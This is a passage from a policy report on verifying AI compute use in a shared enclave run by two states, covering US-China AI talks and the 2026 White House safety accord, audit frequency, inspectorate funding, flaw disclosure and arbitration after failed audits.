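| Writing the rules | Joint commission, using formats from technical standards bodies | Both states sign every version |
| Accrediting auditors | Panel from both states and third countries | Neither state can approve a firm alone |
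| Inspecting the site | The inspectorate, with private laboratories for device tests | It has no vote on the rules |
| Ruling on disputes | Three arbitrators | They may not work for the operator, the inspectorate or a supplier |

A company and its regulator could use existing institutions. The regulator would write the rules, a national accreditation body would approve private auditors, and the courts would settle disputes.

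### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

As of early December 2026, the United States and China had not announced any plan for a shared enclave or a standard for one. In September, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold regular talks on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Stan (2026) noted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House fact sheet did not define an incident.

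Officials were to settle the details at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026). The day before the summit began, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that China's account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but that the leaders announced no major breakthrough.

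US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such agreement in the written statements from the talks, so an inspector would have no written terms to check compliance against. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance.

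Testing offers slightly more reason for optimism. Before the summit, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange could eventually lead to shared methods for the kind of safety test in the illustration. It would not require either country to run the other's test on a secret model.

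The US government has also set limits on cooperation. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in September that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that Trump said he would "rather not integrate" because the United States was ahead. An enclave would let both countries keep their models secret, which might partly answer that concern. But their engineers would have to study the same chips and defences, and Washington might not want to share that knowledge.

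Outside government, researchers from China and Western countries are already writing together about verification. On 24 November, the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that promotes international cooperation on AI safety, published the paper by Shih and colleagues. It discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and ways for the two countries to develop verification technology that both would trust. The paper commits neither government to anything, but a group like this could write the first draft of a standard. Kratsios objects to global control, so a technical document for two countries would probably meet less resistance in Washington than an agency created by treaty.

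### External auditors under the White House accord

American AI companies have separately promised to let outsiders check their safety controls. On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Under the accord, each company should have four layers: internal controls, a team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees the results.

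The one-page AI accord names no auditors and sets no detailed standards for their work, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. No federal agency supervises compliance, and there are no penalties. Kumari writes in *US AI accord* that the accord does not prescribe a single testing method. Desai warns that two companies could therefore meet the same commitment through audits of very different quality.

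A former official of the US committee that reviews foreign investments makes a related criticism in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The committee's agreements with companies must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The accord mostly describes what the signatories "believe" each company "should" do, and nobody can prove that a company has broken such a statement. An enclave standard needs sentences that an inspector can check, such as "the operator shall answer every attestation challenge within ten minutes", rather than vague ones like "the operator should keep the inspectorate informed".

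On 3 December, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Some auditors may therefore start work before their clients have decided what the controls must achieve. States A and B should finish the criteria before their auditors start work.

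Anthropic has gone further by promising to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the commitment in a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match it. People who are on site every day can notice problems that an annual visitor would miss, but they may also become friendly with the staff, as the British and Norwegian teams did in their warhead exercises. The enclave's inspectorate should therefore keep a permanent team in the building but rotate its members.

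### Periodic audits and continuous evidence

An audit once or four times a year is too infrequent to catch a short violation while it is happening. If a forbidden job lasts $d$ days and inspectors make $n$ visits on random days, the probability that at least one visit falls during the job is about

$$P = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{d}{365}\right)^n$$

The 999 accelerators that the illustrative safety test leaves idle could reach the treaty limit discussed earlier in about 12 days. Inspectors would have about a 13 per cent chance of being there during that period if they visited four times a year, and an 82 per cent chance if they visited 52 times. They could also find traces later, but a careful operator would try to remove them.

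For routine checks, the enclave should rely on machine-generated evidence such as attestation reports, traffic hashes and sensor readings. This evidence can arrive every few minutes, and it leaves a record that inspectors can examine after the job has ended.

People still have to look for problems that hashes and other machine reports don't show, such as two technicians who have started sharing a key card or a camera that no longer covers the loading door. Ruiloba Portilla found only one standard on protecting software while it runs, so whoever writes the enclave's standard would have to draft many of the requirements for continuous monitoring themselves.

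Some commercial auditors already combine the two methods. Desai describes a new service that joins a conventional security audit with technical tests of AI agents, repeated every quarter. A reasonable schedule for the enclave would be continuous attestation, at least one surprise visit a week, and a full annual audit by people from outside the inspectorate.

The annual auditors should also test the monitoring with planted violations. With the consent of both states, they could start an unapproved but harmless image on a random server and see whether anyone notices. If the inspectorate catches all of 20 such tests, the auditors can be 95 per cent confident that its detection rate is at least

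$$0.05^{1/20} \approx 86\%$$

This result applies only to violations similar to the planted ones. The auditors should therefore use new methods each year and keep them secret from the inspectorate until the tests are over.

### Who pays and who may see the findings

The operator should not pay its auditors directly, and the inspectorate should not have to ask either state for money each month. States A and B could each pay half of a two-year budget in advance into an account that neither can freeze alone. If one state stopped paying, the inspectorate could keep working for a time or close the enclave safely.

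A small enclave would be expensive to inspect. If the inspectorate costs $10 million a year and the 1,024 accelerators provide about 9 million chip-hours, inspection would add about $1.11 to the cost of each chip-hour, even if every accelerator ran all the time. Charging tenants per job would spread the cost according to use, but a fixed contribution is safer because per-job fees would give the inspectorate a financial reason to approve more jobs.

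Both states should normally receive each audit report at the same time. The operator may correct factual errors, but should not be able to delay the report or change its conclusions. As Desai advises, the report should state what the auditors examined, what they left out and what they found. Otherwise, readers could mistake a favourable report on the servers for approval of the whole building.

Security flaws need different treatment, because immediately reporting a way to steal A's model to both states would tell B how to do it. The inspectorate should first disconnect the affected servers and tell both states that it has found a serious flaw. A would receive the technical details at once, and B after the repair or after 30 days, whichever came first. If the enclave were still vulnerable after 30 days, A's model should already have been removed from it.

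An annual public summary could list the number of inspections, failures and unresolved disputes. These figures would help other governments decide whether to trust results from the enclave.

### After a failed audit

The response to a failed audit should depend on what went wrong and who caused it. Suppose auditors find an unlogged software image on server 41. The inspectorate isolates the server immediately and informs both states within 24 hours. The operator has seven days to explain how the image got there. The other 127 servers can keep working if fresh attestation shows they are running approved software.

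If the operator made an honest mistake, it should pay for the investigation and correct its procedures. If it concealed the image, the two states should replace the operator. If A secretly arranged the job, the enclave should suspend A's jobs but let B keep using the machines. Closing the whole hall would also punish B and might discourage it from reporting violations.

If A denied responsibility, each state would appoint one arbitrator, and those two would choose a third. If a state refused to take part, an outside official would appoint its arbitrator. The Secretary-General of the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague already does this in some cases. The arbitrators should have a fixed period, say 30 days, to decide whether a violation occurred and who was responsible.

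The arbitrators may need to examine evidence that A cannot show to B. They could read it inside the enclave, with A's experts present, and release only their decision and any reasons that do not reveal secrets. B would have to trust at least the arbitrator it appointed. That arbitrator should be able to publish a dissent, which would alert B if the other two had ignored important evidence.

No arbitrator can force a powerful state to accept a ruling. If A rejects one, B should have the right to withdraw its encrypted data, stop supplying keys and end its participation. A's main reason to comply would be to keep its access to the enclave and B's cooperation. If A expects to gain more from the violation than it would lose by leaving, a well-designed audit can expose the violation but may not prevent it.

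The rules also have to prevent false complaints, since B could repeatedly accuse A of cheating to interrupt its research. The standard could give each state four complaints a year that each stop a server for up to 14 days, and return a complaint whenever the arbitrators uphold it. Four unsuccessful complaints would take away at most 56 server-days, or about 0.12 per cent of the hall's annual capacity. The inspectorate would still investigate further complaints, but the server would keep running unless inspectors found evidence of a problem.
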